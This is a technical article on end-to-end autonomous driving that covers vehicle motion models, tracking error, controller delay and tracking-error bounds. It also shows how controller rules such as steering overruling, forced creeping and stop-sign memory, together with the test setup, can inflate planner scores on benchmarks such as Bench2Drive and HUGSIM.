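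Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues address both problems in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) by placing a model of the car between the network's output and the training loss. The network predicts a sequence of steering, throttle and brake commands. Smooth functions keep the commands within the car's limits, the vehicle model computes the resulting positions, and the loss compares those positions with the expert's. Because every step is differentiable, training can trace a position error back to the commands that caused it. The vehicle model's parameters stay fixed.

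One of their models, the kinematic bicycle model, treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, it updates position (x, y), heading θ and speed v at each time step Δt:

x ← x + v · cos θ · Δt
y ← y + v · sin θ · Δt
θ ← θ + (v / L) · tan δ · Δt
v ← v + a · Δt

L is the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle and a the acceleration. All four updates use the values from the start of the step. The paper sets L to 2.9 m and Δt to 0.5 s. With these values, an invented command to hold 5 m/s with a steering angle of 0.1 radians gives predicted waypoints over four steps of (2.5, 0), (5.0, 0.2), (7.5, 0.6) and (9.9, 1.3), in metres ahead and to the left.

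A car that obeyed the model exactly would follow a circular arc and be 1.7 m to the left after two seconds. The calculation gives 1.3 m because it holds the heading constant during each half second. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues therefore also tested fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a more accurate integration method that evaluates the motion several times per step. It made results vary less between training checkpoints. They also built a second vehicle model, in which curvature changes gradually instead of jumping.

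They applied the method to MILE and CIL++, two camera-based planners that output commands, and tested them on Dev10. The table gives driving scores with the more accurate integration.

| Planner | Trained on commands | Through the bicycle model | Through the gradual-curvature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILE | 51.7 ± 1.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 58.6 ± 1.2 |
| CIL++ | 43.6 ± 1.5 | 62.8 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 1.6 |

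Route completion rose from 52–57% to at least 80% in every case. The gains are large, but Dev10 has only ten routes, and the developers used those same routes to select each planner's best checkpoint. The ± values show variation between repeated tests of one checkpoint, not between training runs.

The team also trained a small neural network to convert commands into waypoints without a built-in vehicle model. In the first version of NAVSIM, CIL++ scored slightly higher with this learned converter (84.5) than with the bicycle model (83.3). In the second version, a harder test that also starts from positions off the recorded drive, it scored 21.0 with the learned converter and 27.3 with the bicycle model. A learned converter can fit the recorded positions without following the physics of how a car moves, and that seems to become a handicap away from the recorded path.

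Both vehicle models assume a flat road, and the gradual-curvature model assumes that the car starts by driving straight. Both models also describe one particular car, so a car that responds differently to the same commands will not reach the predicted positions.

### What an engineer can check in each format

The formats differ in what someone can learn from the output before the car acts on it.

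| Output | Visible in the output | Not visible without more information |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Where the car should be at each moment | Whether a middling speed is a choice or an average, and where to steer at a standstill |
| Path and target speed | The line, even at a standstill, and the probability of each speed if the planner exposes it | When the car will reach each point |
| Path and speed profile | The line and the timing | Other options the planner considered, unless it exposes their scores |
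| Commands | Sudden steering, or throttle and brake together | Where the car will go |

Waypoints are the easiest to compare with predicted positions of other road users, because both give a place and a time. A path with a target speed can be compared only by assuming how quickly the car will reach that speed. With a target speed of 0, a car travelling at 29 km/h stops in 5.4 m if it brakes hard at 6 m/s² and in 16 m if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². The same planner output could therefore stop the car before it reaches a pedestrian 10 m ahead or fail to, depending on how hard the car brakes.

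A single command reveals the least about what the planner intends. At 20 commands a second and 29 km/h, it covers the next 0.4 m of driving. If the brake command is zero with a pedestrian 15 m ahead, the network may be about to brake or may have missed the pedestrian. A vehicle model can turn a longer sequence of commands into positions, which show where the planner intends to go. In *Hydra-NeXt*, one part of the planner proposes command sequences and another produces a trajectory. Choosing the sequence that best followed the trajectory, rather than one at random, raised the driving score from 51.2 to 56.5.

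A plan that passes every such check still does not determine how the car will drive. *Beyond Planning* tests two controllers that received plans from the same network on Bench2Drive. Compared with a PID controller, the controller developed for that planner reduced mean jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) by 47%, switched the brakes on and off 64% less often at a similar speed, and kept the car 21% closer to the planned line.

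## When the car cannot follow the plan

Tracking error is the difference between the planned motion and the car's actual motion. A car can be to the side of its plan, ahead of it, behind it, or pointing the wrong way. A sideways error of 0.5 m may be enough to hit a parked car, and a car 3 m ahead of a braking plan may hit the vehicle in front. These errors come from delay, plans that exceed the car's limits, a controller tuned for another vehicle, and changes in load or road grip.

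### Plans beyond the car's limits

Steering limits how tightly a car can turn. With 2.9 m between the axles and front wheels that turn 30°, the tightest possible circle has a radius of about 5 m. Tyre grip sets another limit, which turning and braking share:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μ · g, with a_y = v²/R

Here a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y the sideways acceleration, v the speed, R the radius of the bend, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), and μ the grip coefficient, roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow. At 10 m/s on a bend of 50 m radius, a_y is 2 m/s², which uses a quarter of the grip on dry asphalt. On packed snow it uses all of the grip, so the car could not brake in the bend without sliding.

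A learned planner can break such limits while staying close to the expert's path, because the imitation loss compares positions and the limits apply to the differences between them. In an invented example, a car drives straight at a steady 10 m/s and the expert keeps doing so, which puts waypoints half a second apart at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m. The network puts them at 5.0, 10.6, 14.8 and 20.0 m. Its average error is 0.2 m, well below the 0.73 m that UniAD averaged in open-loop testing. The acceleration at each waypoint p_k follows from its neighbours:

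a_k = (p_(k+1) − 2p_k + p_(k−1)) / Δt²

The accelerations at the first three waypoints are 2.4, −5.6 and 4.0 m/s², so a car following the plan would accelerate, brake hard and accelerate again on an empty road.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* reports how often planners exceeded HUGSIM's limits on acceleration, jerk, yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and yaw acceleration. VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generating network, broke at least one limit at 44% of its waypoints, and UniAD did so at 16%. The violations were concentrated in the middle of the plans. Most cars can brake harder on dry asphalt than HUGSIM's limit of 4.05 m/s², so a car could probably have followed many of these plans, though the ride would have been rough.

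### Delay

Suppose a car enters the 50 m bend at 10 m/s and its steering responds 0.2 s late. The road turns at v/R, or 0.2 radians per second, so the car's heading is off by

φ = (v/R) · τ = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 rad

where τ is the delay. If nothing corrects the heading, the car moves 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 m sideways over the next 10 m. That is half of the 0.8 m that a typical car has to spare on each side of its lane.

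The sideways speed is v · φ, which equals the sideways acceleration multiplied by the delay. With a 0.2 s delay, a car at 20 m/s on a 200 m bend therefore drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s. Feedback normally corrects the drift, but the correction is also 0.2 s late. If the controller reacts strongly, the car can overshoot and start to weave.

Part of the delay is computing time. LAD, a planner that includes a small language model, can write a short explanation before its plan. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times of 43 ms for the plan alone, 102 ms with an explanation of up to 10 tokens (words or parts of words) and 222 ms with up to 40. At 10 m/s, the car travels 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2 m in those times.

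The car's machinery adds further delay. According to measurements in *Beyond Planning*, the simulated car used in Bench2Drive takes 0.4 s to steer from straight ahead to full lock, and its engine and brakes lag by about 0.1 s and 0.05 s.

Software can compensate for delay in computing a path along a fixed road. *Beyond Planning* introduces DIVA, a system that shifts and rotates the last planned path to match how far the car has moved and turned since the camera image. It then computes a new command 20 times a second. With perception slowed to 5 updates a second, DIVA's driving score barely changed, while the same network's score collapsed when it held each command until the next update. A PID controller that followed the shifted path also kept most of its score. But shifting the path cannot account for a pedestrian who stepped out after the image was taken.

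### Another vehicle, a heavier load, a slippery road

Controller gains are based on assumptions about the vehicle. If half throttle accelerates an empty van at 2 m/s², the same command gives about 1.5 m/s² when the van is 30% heavier. The integral term of a PID controller eventually corrects the shortfall, but the van is behind its plan until then.

*CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026) kept each controller's settings fixed across three learned models of a 1:43-scale race car and added sensor noise, a 20 ms steering delay, 5% more mass and 10% less grip. The PID controller completed a lap in 6.3 s and 6.4 s on two models and 16.3 s on the third. Another feedback controller finished on two models and failed on the third. The car is a toy, and the disturbances acted together, so their effects cannot be separated. The experiment still shows how much a controller's performance depends on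 the vehicle.

DIVA tries to detect such changes while the car is driving. An observer, a filter that runs alongside the controller, predicts the car's speed and yaw rate from a vehicle model, compares them with measurements, and attributes the difference to a steering offset and an unexplained acceleration. It passes both estimates to the controller. In one test, the developers added a constant offset of 0.10 to the steering input during a left turn at night. The observer's estimate converged within 0.25 s, and the two controllers that used it stayed in the lane, while two without it left the lane and hit roadside structures.

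An observer can't do the same for grip. In DIVA's vehicle model, the sideways force on an axle is

F = μN · tanh(Cα / μN)

where N is the load on the axle, C the tyre stiffness and α the slip angle, between where the tyre points and where it moves. For small α, this is close to Cα, and μ drops out. If a car uses a fifth of its available grip and the grip then halves, the force at the same slip angle falls by less than 4%. The difference becomes clear only when the tyres are close to sliding. *Beyond Planning* reports friction as a negative result for this reason.

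Bench2Drive is also a poor test of driving with low grip. The tyres of its simulated car have grip coefficients of 2.40 at the front and 2.65 at the rear, about three times that of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. DIVA's training reduced grip to as little as 40% of the simulated car's normal value, but that still leaves 0.96 at the front, close to the grip of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

### The imitation gap

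Most learned planners copy the motion that an expert's car achieved, and the controller then tracks that motion imperfectly. If the controller always runs 0.3 m wide in bends, a planner that copies the expert perfectly will send the car 0.3 m wide in every bend. The planner would have to aim further inside to put the car on the expert's path, but it cannot learn this from the recordings because the controller plays no part in training. Once the car is off the expert's path, the network has to plan from a position that is absent from its training data.

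Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this the imitation gap in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced PlanTF, a planner for nuPlan. To measure the gap, they replaced the network with the human driver's recorded path, equivalent to perfect imitation, and had different controllers follow it. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100, with other traffic moving as recorded. The hard scenes are those where a strong rule-based planner did worst.

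| Controller | Random scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tracking | 96.63 | 91.61 |
| LQR, nuPlan's default | 94.03 | 85.96 |
| Learned adapter | 96.3 | 91.65 |

The default controller lowered the score by 5.65 points on the hard scenes, even though the plan was a path a human had driven. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adapter, a small network that turns the plan into commands, with rewards for staying near the planned position and penalties for abrupt commands. The adapter recovered all 5.65 points, but they tested it only on human paths, which are smoother than most network plans.

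nuPlan's LQR controller is a large part of the problem. LQR calculates the best commands for a linear system, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. A car is not linear, since the same steering angle turns it faster at higher speed. Iterative LQR (iLQR) simulates the drive along the plan, makes a linear approximation around each point of that drive, improves the commands and repeats. Ghosh and colleagues cite *CaRL* (2025) as showing that even the human path loses about 3 points with LQR compared with iLQR.

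Ghosh and colleagues also tested LAD, a learned planner. When they changed only its controller, from LQR to iLQR, its score on nuPlan's standard scenes rose from 78.40 to 82.47. The learned planners in their comparison, all using LQR, scored from 77.07 to 83.31, so the gain is about two thirds of the difference between the weakest and the strongest. Some of the apparent differences between planners may therefore come from how well their plans suit one controller.

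LAD gained about a point more than the human path did in *CaRL*. This is weak evidence that a network loses more than a recorded path, because the difference is small and the two figures come from separate experiments. A network might be expected to lose more, since a recorded path cannot react to unfamiliar states and its loss comes from tracking alone.

Two other experiments show more directly how much an unfamiliar state can affect a planner. In a left-turn scene, Cheng and colleagues changed the steering angle given to one of their planners from 0.15 to 0.5 radians and left the scene unchanged. The planned path went off the road. They also trained a planner on examples with the car displaced at random. Its score rose from 71.86 to 74.28, and to 85.99 when they also recalculated the scene's coordinates from the displaced position. Replacing the human's path with a computed recovery path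 as the training target lowered the score from 85.99 to 81.35. Training on shifted camera views in CARLA was similar and used the expert's original path as the label.

A simpler controller sometimes works better than a more elaborate one. In AlpaSim, the VaVAM planner scored 11.0 with the simulator's default controller, which predicts the car's motion with a nonlinear vehicle model, and 32.8 with a controller that uses a linear model. Both runs used the same 441 scenes.

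### Training the controller through a model of the car

DIVA trains its controller through a vehicle model, as Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues did for planners that output commands. Its developers first measured how the simulated car responded to steady, stepped and oscillating commands, then fitted a model that includes the actuators' delays. The first controller trained through this model used smooth, moderate throttle, which the measurements had barely covered, and the model overestimated the car's speed. They corrected the model with data from that controller's driving and trained again.

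The planner outputs a path and probabilities for a set of target speeds. A small network replaces the PID controller and receives this plan, features of the scene, the car's speed and yaw rate, and the observer's estimates. It outputs commands for the next two seconds, and the loss compares the motion they would produce with the expert's position, heading and speed every quarter of a second. The loss trains both the controller and the planner, but the developers scaled the gradient to the planner down to a tenth.

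The table shows the results on Bench2Drive. The predictive controller uses DIVA's vehicle model and observer but computes its commands by simulating 1,024 candidate sequences at every step.

| Planner | Controller | Driving score | Routes without an infraction | Sideways offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | PID | 83.34 | 67.6% | 0.159 m |
| Trained alone | Predictive | 79.59 | 61.2% | 0.220 m |
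| Trained jointly | PID | 83.80 | 67.1% | 0.126 m |
| Trained jointly | Learned | 86.73 | 71.7% | 0.100 m |

Joint training made almost no difference to the driving score with the PID controller. The gain came from the learned controller, mostly on 52 routes that the developers had selected for difficult steering and speed control. On those routes, replacing the learned controller with PID lowered the score from 69.3 to 60.1. On the other 168 routes, the two controllers scored almost the same, at 92.14 and 91.20.

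Tests on the 52 routes also suggest that the planner needs little or no signal from the controller's errors. With the signal cut off, the score fell by 3.8 points, which is within the test's uncertainty. At full strength, the signal distorted the planner's path, and the score fell by 8.7 points.

The vehicle model matters more. A version that copied the expert's commands without a vehicle model had the smallest steering error on recorded data, 0.0094 against 0.0145 for DIVA, but scored 7.4 points lower when it drove. The dataset stores commands only four times a second, so it can miss a short press of the brake, but the car's recorded motion still includes the effect.

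The predictive controller did worst in traffic because it tracked the full two seconds of the plan, and the planner is unreliable in the distant part. The PID controller uses only the near part of the plan, so it ignores most of those errors. On test routes without traffic, where the planned path had few errors, the predictive controller had the highest driving score in most conditions. An engineer who replaces a crude controller with a precise one should therefore first check how much of the plan is accurate enough to follow.

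DIVA passed 40% of the scenarios that required giving way, compared with 50% for the PID controller. Its developers have not tested it on a real vehicle, where measuring a car's response takes more work than in a simulator.

### Moving the middle waypoints

A developer who cannot retrain the planner can correct its plans before they reach the controller. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* presents such a method, called ECO. It keeps the last waypoint fixed, because the planners' endpoints were more reliable than the points before them. It also fixes the car's current position and two recent ones, so that the new plan continues the actual motion. It then moves the waypoints in between to minimise

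3·S + 8·C + 0.05·D

S adds up the squared changes between successive steps in position and heading, C penalises sharp turns, and D measures the distance from the original plan. In the straight-road example above, the adjustment moves the waypoints from 10.6 and 14.8 m to within 1 cm of 10 and 15 m, and the acceleration and braking disappear. The calculation takes about 21 ms on a processor.

The developers tested ECO on 185 HUGSIM scenes. HUGSIM's main score combines route completion with collisions, road departures, time to a possible collision and comfort. The no-collision column shows one component of that score, and higher is better in both columns.

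| Planner | Main score | No-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 52 → 54 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 69 → 72 |
| Latent TransFuser | 17.9 → 20.7 | 44 → 38 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 55 → 52 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 63 → 62 |

VaVAM gained most, and much of its gain came from comfort, which rose from 14 to 97. Its collision score hardly changed. Its AlpaSim score, which has no comfort component, also rose, from 11.0 to 24.5 with the default controller. At-fault collisions fell from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes, but the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 28.0% to 29.7%.

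With ECO, the main score rose for Latent TransFuser and VAD even though the collision score fell. ECO has no information about other road users, so it may straighten a swerve meant to avoid one. It also cannot add a stop the planner left out, because it does not move the endpoint. Its average gain was 36 points on HUGSIM's easy scenes and 1 to 3 points on the hard and extreme ones, where other cars drive aggressively.

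The corrected plans were easier to follow because they made the steering reach its maximum rate less often. In a replay of 1,500 pairs of plans through HUGSIM's iLQR controller, the share of steps at which this happened fell from 20.1% to 12.9%. The error at the first waypoint stayed about the same, at 0.45 and 0.44 m, so the improvement came from the rest of the plan.

A three-point moving average, a much simpler form of smoothing, also helped. On the part of the test set taken from nuScenes, VaVAM scored 23.1 unaltered, 31.7 with the moving average and 39.6 with ECO. Letting the endpoint move as well reduced ECO's score to 34.4.

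### A known limit on tracking error

How far a planner must stay from an obstacle depends on the car's largest tracking error, not its average. If the developers can prove that the car never strays more than a distance B from its plan, they can enlarge every obstacle by B, and any plan that avoids the enlarged obstacles is then safe to drive. Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced the FaSTrack method for calculating B in *FaSTrack* (2017), and Chen, Herbert and colleagues extended it in a fuller paper, also titled *FaSTrack* (2021).

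The method uses a simple model for planning and a more realistic one for the vehicle, and treats tracking as a game between them. The planned car tries to get away, with help from the worst permitted wind or other disturbance, and the controller tries to keep up. For a vehicle that starts close enough to its plan,

B = max over plans and disturbances, min over controller responses, max over time, of ‖vehicle − plan‖

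Solving the game also gives the controller that achieves the bound. The vehicle can use any other controller as long as it switches to this one when the error approaches B.

In the 2021 paper's car example, the planned car moves at a constant speed of 0.1 and turns at a rate of at most 1.5, in the model's own units. The vehicle model has five state variables, for position, heading, speed and turn rate. The bound on the tracking error was 0.065, and the error stayed below 0.05 in a simulated drive with random disturbances. Calculating the bound took about 23 hours, but the calculation does not depend on the obstacles, so developers can do it in advance. During the drive, looking up a command took about 2 ms. This exact calculation can handle at most about five state variables.

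A larger bound makes the car more cautious. With B at 0.3 m, a car 1.9 m wide needs a gap of 2.5 m, so the planner would have to reject a 2.4 m gap that the car might well fit through.

The guarantee covers only admissible plans, which are those the simple model could produce within its fixed limits. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s², and its developers calculated B as 0.3 m for plans that brake at no more than 4 m/s². The car then has spare braking power to correct errors. If a network outputs a plan that brakes at 7 m/s² from 10 m/s, the plan stops in 7.1 m, but the car needs 10 m. The car stops 2.9 m past the planned point, almost ten times the margin. B does not apply to this plan, even if the plan avoids every enlarged obstacle, because the game did not include plans that brake this hard.

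A learned planner can also break the guarantee when it replaces one plan with the next. In FaSTrack, the planned car moves continuously, even when the route ahead changes. A learned planner plans from scratch many times a second, and its new path can begin with a heading or speed far from the car's own. The car then starts outside the conditions under which the bound holds.

One remedy is to ensure that the car can follow every plan before the controller receives it. ECO comes close, since its corrected plans for VaVAM and UniAD broke HUGSIM's limits at 0% of waypoints in the nuScenes scenes. But ECO's calculation doesn't include those limits, so it can't guarantee that other plans will stay within them. A planner could also choose from a fixed list of trajectories, as LAD does, and its developers could check each one in advance. They would have to check them at every speed at which the car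 might start, because a stop that is easy from 5 m/s may be impossible from 15 m/s.

An admissible plan is safe only if the vehicle model is right. On packed snow, the car in the braking example can slow at only about 2 m/s². A plan that brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 12.5 m, but the car needs 25 m. To keep the guarantee, the software would have to lower the planner's braking limit and recalculate the bound before the car reaches the snow. DIVA's observer could not provide that advance warning.

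## When the controller or the test setup drives for the planner

Tracking errors make a car drive worse than its plan, but a controller can also make it drive better than its plan by following steering or speed rules that don't come from the learned planner. These rules can be useful on the road, but they make test results misleading because the score includes driving that the planner did not do. The planner's faults may then go unnoticed until someone changes the controller.

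### Two steering angles

Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the planned steering, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call steering overruling. They found that the controller computes three candidate steering angles, including one toward a point about 4 m ahead on the planner's path and one toward the target point, regardless of the plan. It steers toward the target point whenever that angle is the smaller of these two or the tracking error is large. The rule is meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands, but in some scenarios it replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames.

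In two examples with invented numbers, the car is in a straight lane and the target point is 30 m ahead.

- The car has drifted 0.5 m to the left, and the network plans to go further left. Its path is 0.6 m to the left at 4 m ahead, so the planned angle is arctan(0.6/4), or 9° to the left. The target point lies 1° to the right. The controller picks the smaller angle and steers back toward the middle of the lane.
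- The car is in the middle of the lane, and the network plans to pass a parked van on the left. Its path is 1 m to the left at 4 m ahead, which gives an angle of 14°. The target point is straight ahead, at 0°. The controller again picks the smaller angle and drives at the van.

In both cases the controller receives a plan to steer left, and nothing in the comparison of angles separates an error from a swerve.

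Unless the tracking error is large, the rule can only make the steering gentler. If the road bends right and the network plans to go straight, the planned angle is 0°, which is smaller than the angle to the target point, so the controller follows the plan out of the lane. The rule therefore helps a planner that steers too sharply or erratically more than one that turns too late.

The rule also keeps a planner's small errors from adding up, so a closed-loop test reveals less about how the planner copes with them.

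### Ten routes with the rule switched off

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran UniAD and VAD with the rule disabled, so that each planner did its own steering. They used the ten Dev10 routes, one for each category of scenario. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and the number of routes it completed without an infraction fell from three to none. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49, and it still completed three routes without an infraction. The gap between the two planners' scores grew from about 1 point to more than 30.

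They also tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers toward the target point. It scored 48.57 and completed two routes without an infraction. It can score this well because the routes are short and an infraction removes only part of the score. With the default controller, UniAD and VAD beat the baseline by less than 5 points. With its own steering, UniAD scored less than half as much as the baseline.

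VAD's score did not change, perhaps because the rule rarely acted, or because it corrected drift on some routes and cancelled swerves on others and the effects balanced out. Counting the overruled frames for each planner and recording the outcome on each route would distinguish these explanations.

With only ten routes, one route whose score changes from 0 to 100 moves the average by 10 points. UniAD's fall of 34 points must therefore come from at least four routes, but smaller differences are harder to trust. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by largely the same team, lists UniAD at 45.12 on the same ten routes, 8 points below the 53.42 in the overruling study. The difference may come from a different training run or test setup.

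The finding covers only two planners, UniAD and VAD. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues checked eight systems and found that only these two pass their waypoints to the default controller. The others have their own controllers, which may contain other rules. Some developers also modify the default controller. For example, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* moved the aim point, which changes the planned angle. If the overruling rule remained in place, it would act in different frames.

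### Target points at the wrong distance

UniAD's score of 19.76 also partly reflects the test setup, because the test software gave it target points unlike those in its training data. In the training recordings, the target point moves smoothly ahead of the car at a median distance of 4.94 m, and it is between 4.06 and 6.60 m away in 90% of frames. It changes by more than 1.5 m in fewer than 4% of frames.

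The test software keeps only a small fraction of the route's points, then passes on the next one outside a 4 m radius. The target point is therefore roughly ten times farther away than in training, and it jumps by tens of metres when the software switches to the next point. For UniAD, the median distance was 64.6 m, and the point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames. For VAD, the median was 16.6 m. The medians may differ so much because the cars drove differently and so spent different amounts of time near each point.

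The target-point shortcut does the most harm when the target point is distant. The navigation command is then wrong too, because the software reads it from the same position in the route list. In an example from the study, a car receives "turn right" too early and begins to rotate, then receives "straight" at the junction, when its heading and the shape of the road both fit the right turn. The training data never paired that command with that situation, so the network's behavior is unpredictable, and a compromise between the two directions could be dangerous.

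The corrected rule uses the full route, with points about 1 m apart, and an index into the list that only moves forward. At every step, the software does the following:

1. It looks at the point at the current index.
2. If that point is behind the car or closer than 4.06 m, it moves to the next point and checks again.
3. Otherwise it passes the point and its command to the planner.

A simpler rule, which moves to the next point only when the car has passed the current one, would let the distance to the target point shrink to almost zero. Checking repeatedly within a step also makes the distance independent of how often the software runs, which differs between data collection and testing. The 4.06 m is the distance that 5% of training frames fall below. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed it before the tests, without tuning it to raise the score.

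With overruling off and the new rule in place, the median distance was 6.28 m for UniAD and 6.09 m for VAD. UniAD's driving score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. Each gain is smaller than the 8-point gap between the two published figures for UniAD on these routes, so the evidence that better target points improve driving is suggestive at most. The evidence that UniAD scores low in this setup is much stronger, since its score was still about half its score with the default setup.

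The repair worked better for UniAD than for VAD. For UniAD, the 95th-percentile distance fell from 130.2 to 20.0 m, and the share of frames with the point behind the car fell to 0.9%. For VAD, the 95th-percentile distance fell only from 48.8 to 45.6 m, and the share with the point behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%. In those frames, the car had left its intended path and the route ran back behind it. No sampling rule can make such frames resemble the training data, because the expert always stayed on the route.

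On all 220 Bench2Drive routes, with both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18. The gap is about 9 points, compared with 33 on Dev10, so Dev10's ten routes exaggerate the difference. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists earlier scores on the full set of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, which would mean the corrections reversed the order of the two planners. This is weaker evidence than a rerun with and without the corrections, because the earlier scores come from other test runs and Bench2Drive's own developers had found VAD slightly ahead in 2024.

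### Getting a stuck car moving

Some rules act on speed instead of steering. A common one forces the car to creep forward after a long stop, because networks trained by imitation sometimes stop and never set off again. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded twice a second, yields about 60 frames, and in nearly all of them the correct action is to stay stopped. A network can learn from such data that a stationary car should remain stationary. The problem became more prominent as the training set grew with more data of the same kind.

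In *TransFuser*, if the car has not moved for 55 seconds, longer than the expected wait at a red light, the controller sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds. This moves the car at most 6 m. A second rule cancels this movement if the lidar detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car.

The developers tested two versions of the network, with and without the car's speed as an input, on the Longest6 routes.

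| Network | Creeping | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without speed input | Off | 46.35 | 78% | 0.63 |
| Without speed input | On | 56.68 | 92% | 0.62 |
| With speed input | Off | 37.34 | 64% | 0.65 |
| With speed input | On | 45.35 | 86% | 0.52 |

Creeping added 14 points of route completion to the standard network, which has no speed input. The gain in driving score is less certain, because the score of 56.68 comes from the best of three training runs and the worst scored 49.49. The worst run still completed 91% of the route, so the gain in completion is probably real.

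The table also shows how a rule can hide a design mistake. The speed input lowers route completion by 14 points without creeping, which makes the fault obvious, but by only 6 with it. Much of the harm shows up in the infraction score instead, which drops from 0.65 to 0.52 when the rule is on. A developer who always tested with creeping would see a planner that finishes most routes but breaks more rules, and might look for the cause in its perception of other traffic.

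The rule applies equally to a car that is stuck and a car that is right to wait. If a police officer holds traffic for longer than 55 seconds and the rectangle in front of the car is empty, the controller will make the car creep forward. In testing, it matters whether the network drives on normally after the 1.5 seconds, because then the rule has only helped it recover from a single failure. If the network stops again until the next forced start, the controller is moving the car along the route 6 m at a time.

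Forced starts would probably also change the results of UniAD and VAD. With the corrected setup, they stood still for 46% and 48% of the time on Bench2Drive, compared with 20% for both TransFuser v6 and PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data. They were right to wait for some of that time, but a creeping rule could raise both planners' scores without any change to the networks.

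*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains why any cure for the inertia problem is hard to judge. A network that applies more throttle gets stuck less often but collides more often. The paper therefore adds the share of drives that end in a collision to the share that fail because the car stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. With this sum, a developer can't improve one rate at the expense of the other unnoticed. But the sum treats a stranded car and a crash as equally bad, so the two rates should also appear separately.

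### A controller that remembers stop signs

In the CARLA towns Jaeger and colleagues used, a car has to stop on a marking painted on the road. Their planner, TransFuser++, often detected the sign and slowed down, but once the car was on the marking, its bonnet hid most of the paint from the camera and the network drove off.

They fixed this outside the network. The controller stores the position of the last stop sign the network detected and updates it as the car moves. When the car reaches that position, the controller brakes until the car has complied with the sign. In the unseen towns, stop-sign infractions fell from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 60 to 70.

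Those 10 points are most of TransFuser++'s lead over TCP on this benchmark. TCP scored 58 on the same routes, with 1.05 stop-sign infractions per kilometre. TransFuser++ leads by 12 points with the rule and by 2 without it, and scores vary by 5 or 6 points between training runs. The rule stores a coordinate, and it could be added to TCP if TCP detected stop signs. It is sound engineering because it gives the system a memory that the network lacks, though the controller relies on the network's detections to use it.

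Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024) keeps TCP's network and steering controller unchanged but raises the speed controller's proportional gain from 5 to 11 and lowers its integral gain from 0.5 to 0.1. It reports better driving. A new network tested with well-tuned gains therefore has an advantage unrelated to learning over an old one tested with its original gains.

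### Testing the planner apart from the rules

A developer who wants to know what the network contributes should first check the test setup against a known result. For *Lao Siji*, the developers gave each planner the same camera arrangement, frame timing and car-state data as in its training set. They then reran the planner garage and came within 0.014 of its published score per scene on average. Without such a check, a low score may only mean that the planner received inputs it was not trained on, as happened with UniAD's target points.

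The next test is to run the planner with each rule switched on and off. Gao and colleagues did this with the planner they built from openpilot, in which a layer of hand-written rules converts the network's plan into the speed the car drives. Without the layer, the planner's AlpaSim score fell by 0.122, but it passed about as many turns as before. Part of the benchmark score therefore came from the rules, while the ability to turn came from the network.

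Rules can interact, so removing them one at a time may give misleading results. Five rules give 32 combinations, which is often too many to run. A smaller set is the full system, the system without each single rule, and the system with no rules. The order of changes also matters. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off overruling before they moved the target points. With overruling on, a new target point would have changed the controller's steering as well as the network's input.

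Each of these runs needs repeating, because CARLA's traffic and sensor noise vary. *TransFuser*'s first trained network scored 59.45, 44.15 and 44.87 in three tests on the same routes, so one run with a rule and one without could differ by 15 points even if the rule did nothing. The test routes should also differ from those used to tune the rule. A lidar braking rule raised *TransFuser*'s score by 7 points on the routes used to tune the rule but lowered it by almost 9 on the CARLA leaderboard.

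The logs should record when each rule acted, how far it changed the command and what happened next. The share of steps in which a rule acted is, on its own, a poor measure of the rule's effect. At 20 steps a second, a 30-second route has 600 steps. Overruling the planner in 300 of them hardly matters if it changes the steering by 0.2° on a straight road, but overruling it in 10 steps beside a parked van can determine whether the car hits the van. For creeping, the useful figures are the number of forced starts per kilometre and how far the car drove after each one before it stopped again.

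A route-only baseline, such as the blind car at 5 m/s, provides a minimum score for comparison. Developers should rerun it whenever they change the routes or the sampling of target points, since it steers using only the target point. A planner that beats it by only a few points gives little evidence that it uses its sensors on those routes. The routes may be the reason, if they contain too few situations in which a blind car fails.

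The remaining step is to disturb one interface at a time and hold everything else fixed. Gao and colleagues did this at the controller's input and output. In the simulators they used, a run with an intervention that changed nothing reproduced the original exactly, so any difference in the other runs came from the change they had made.

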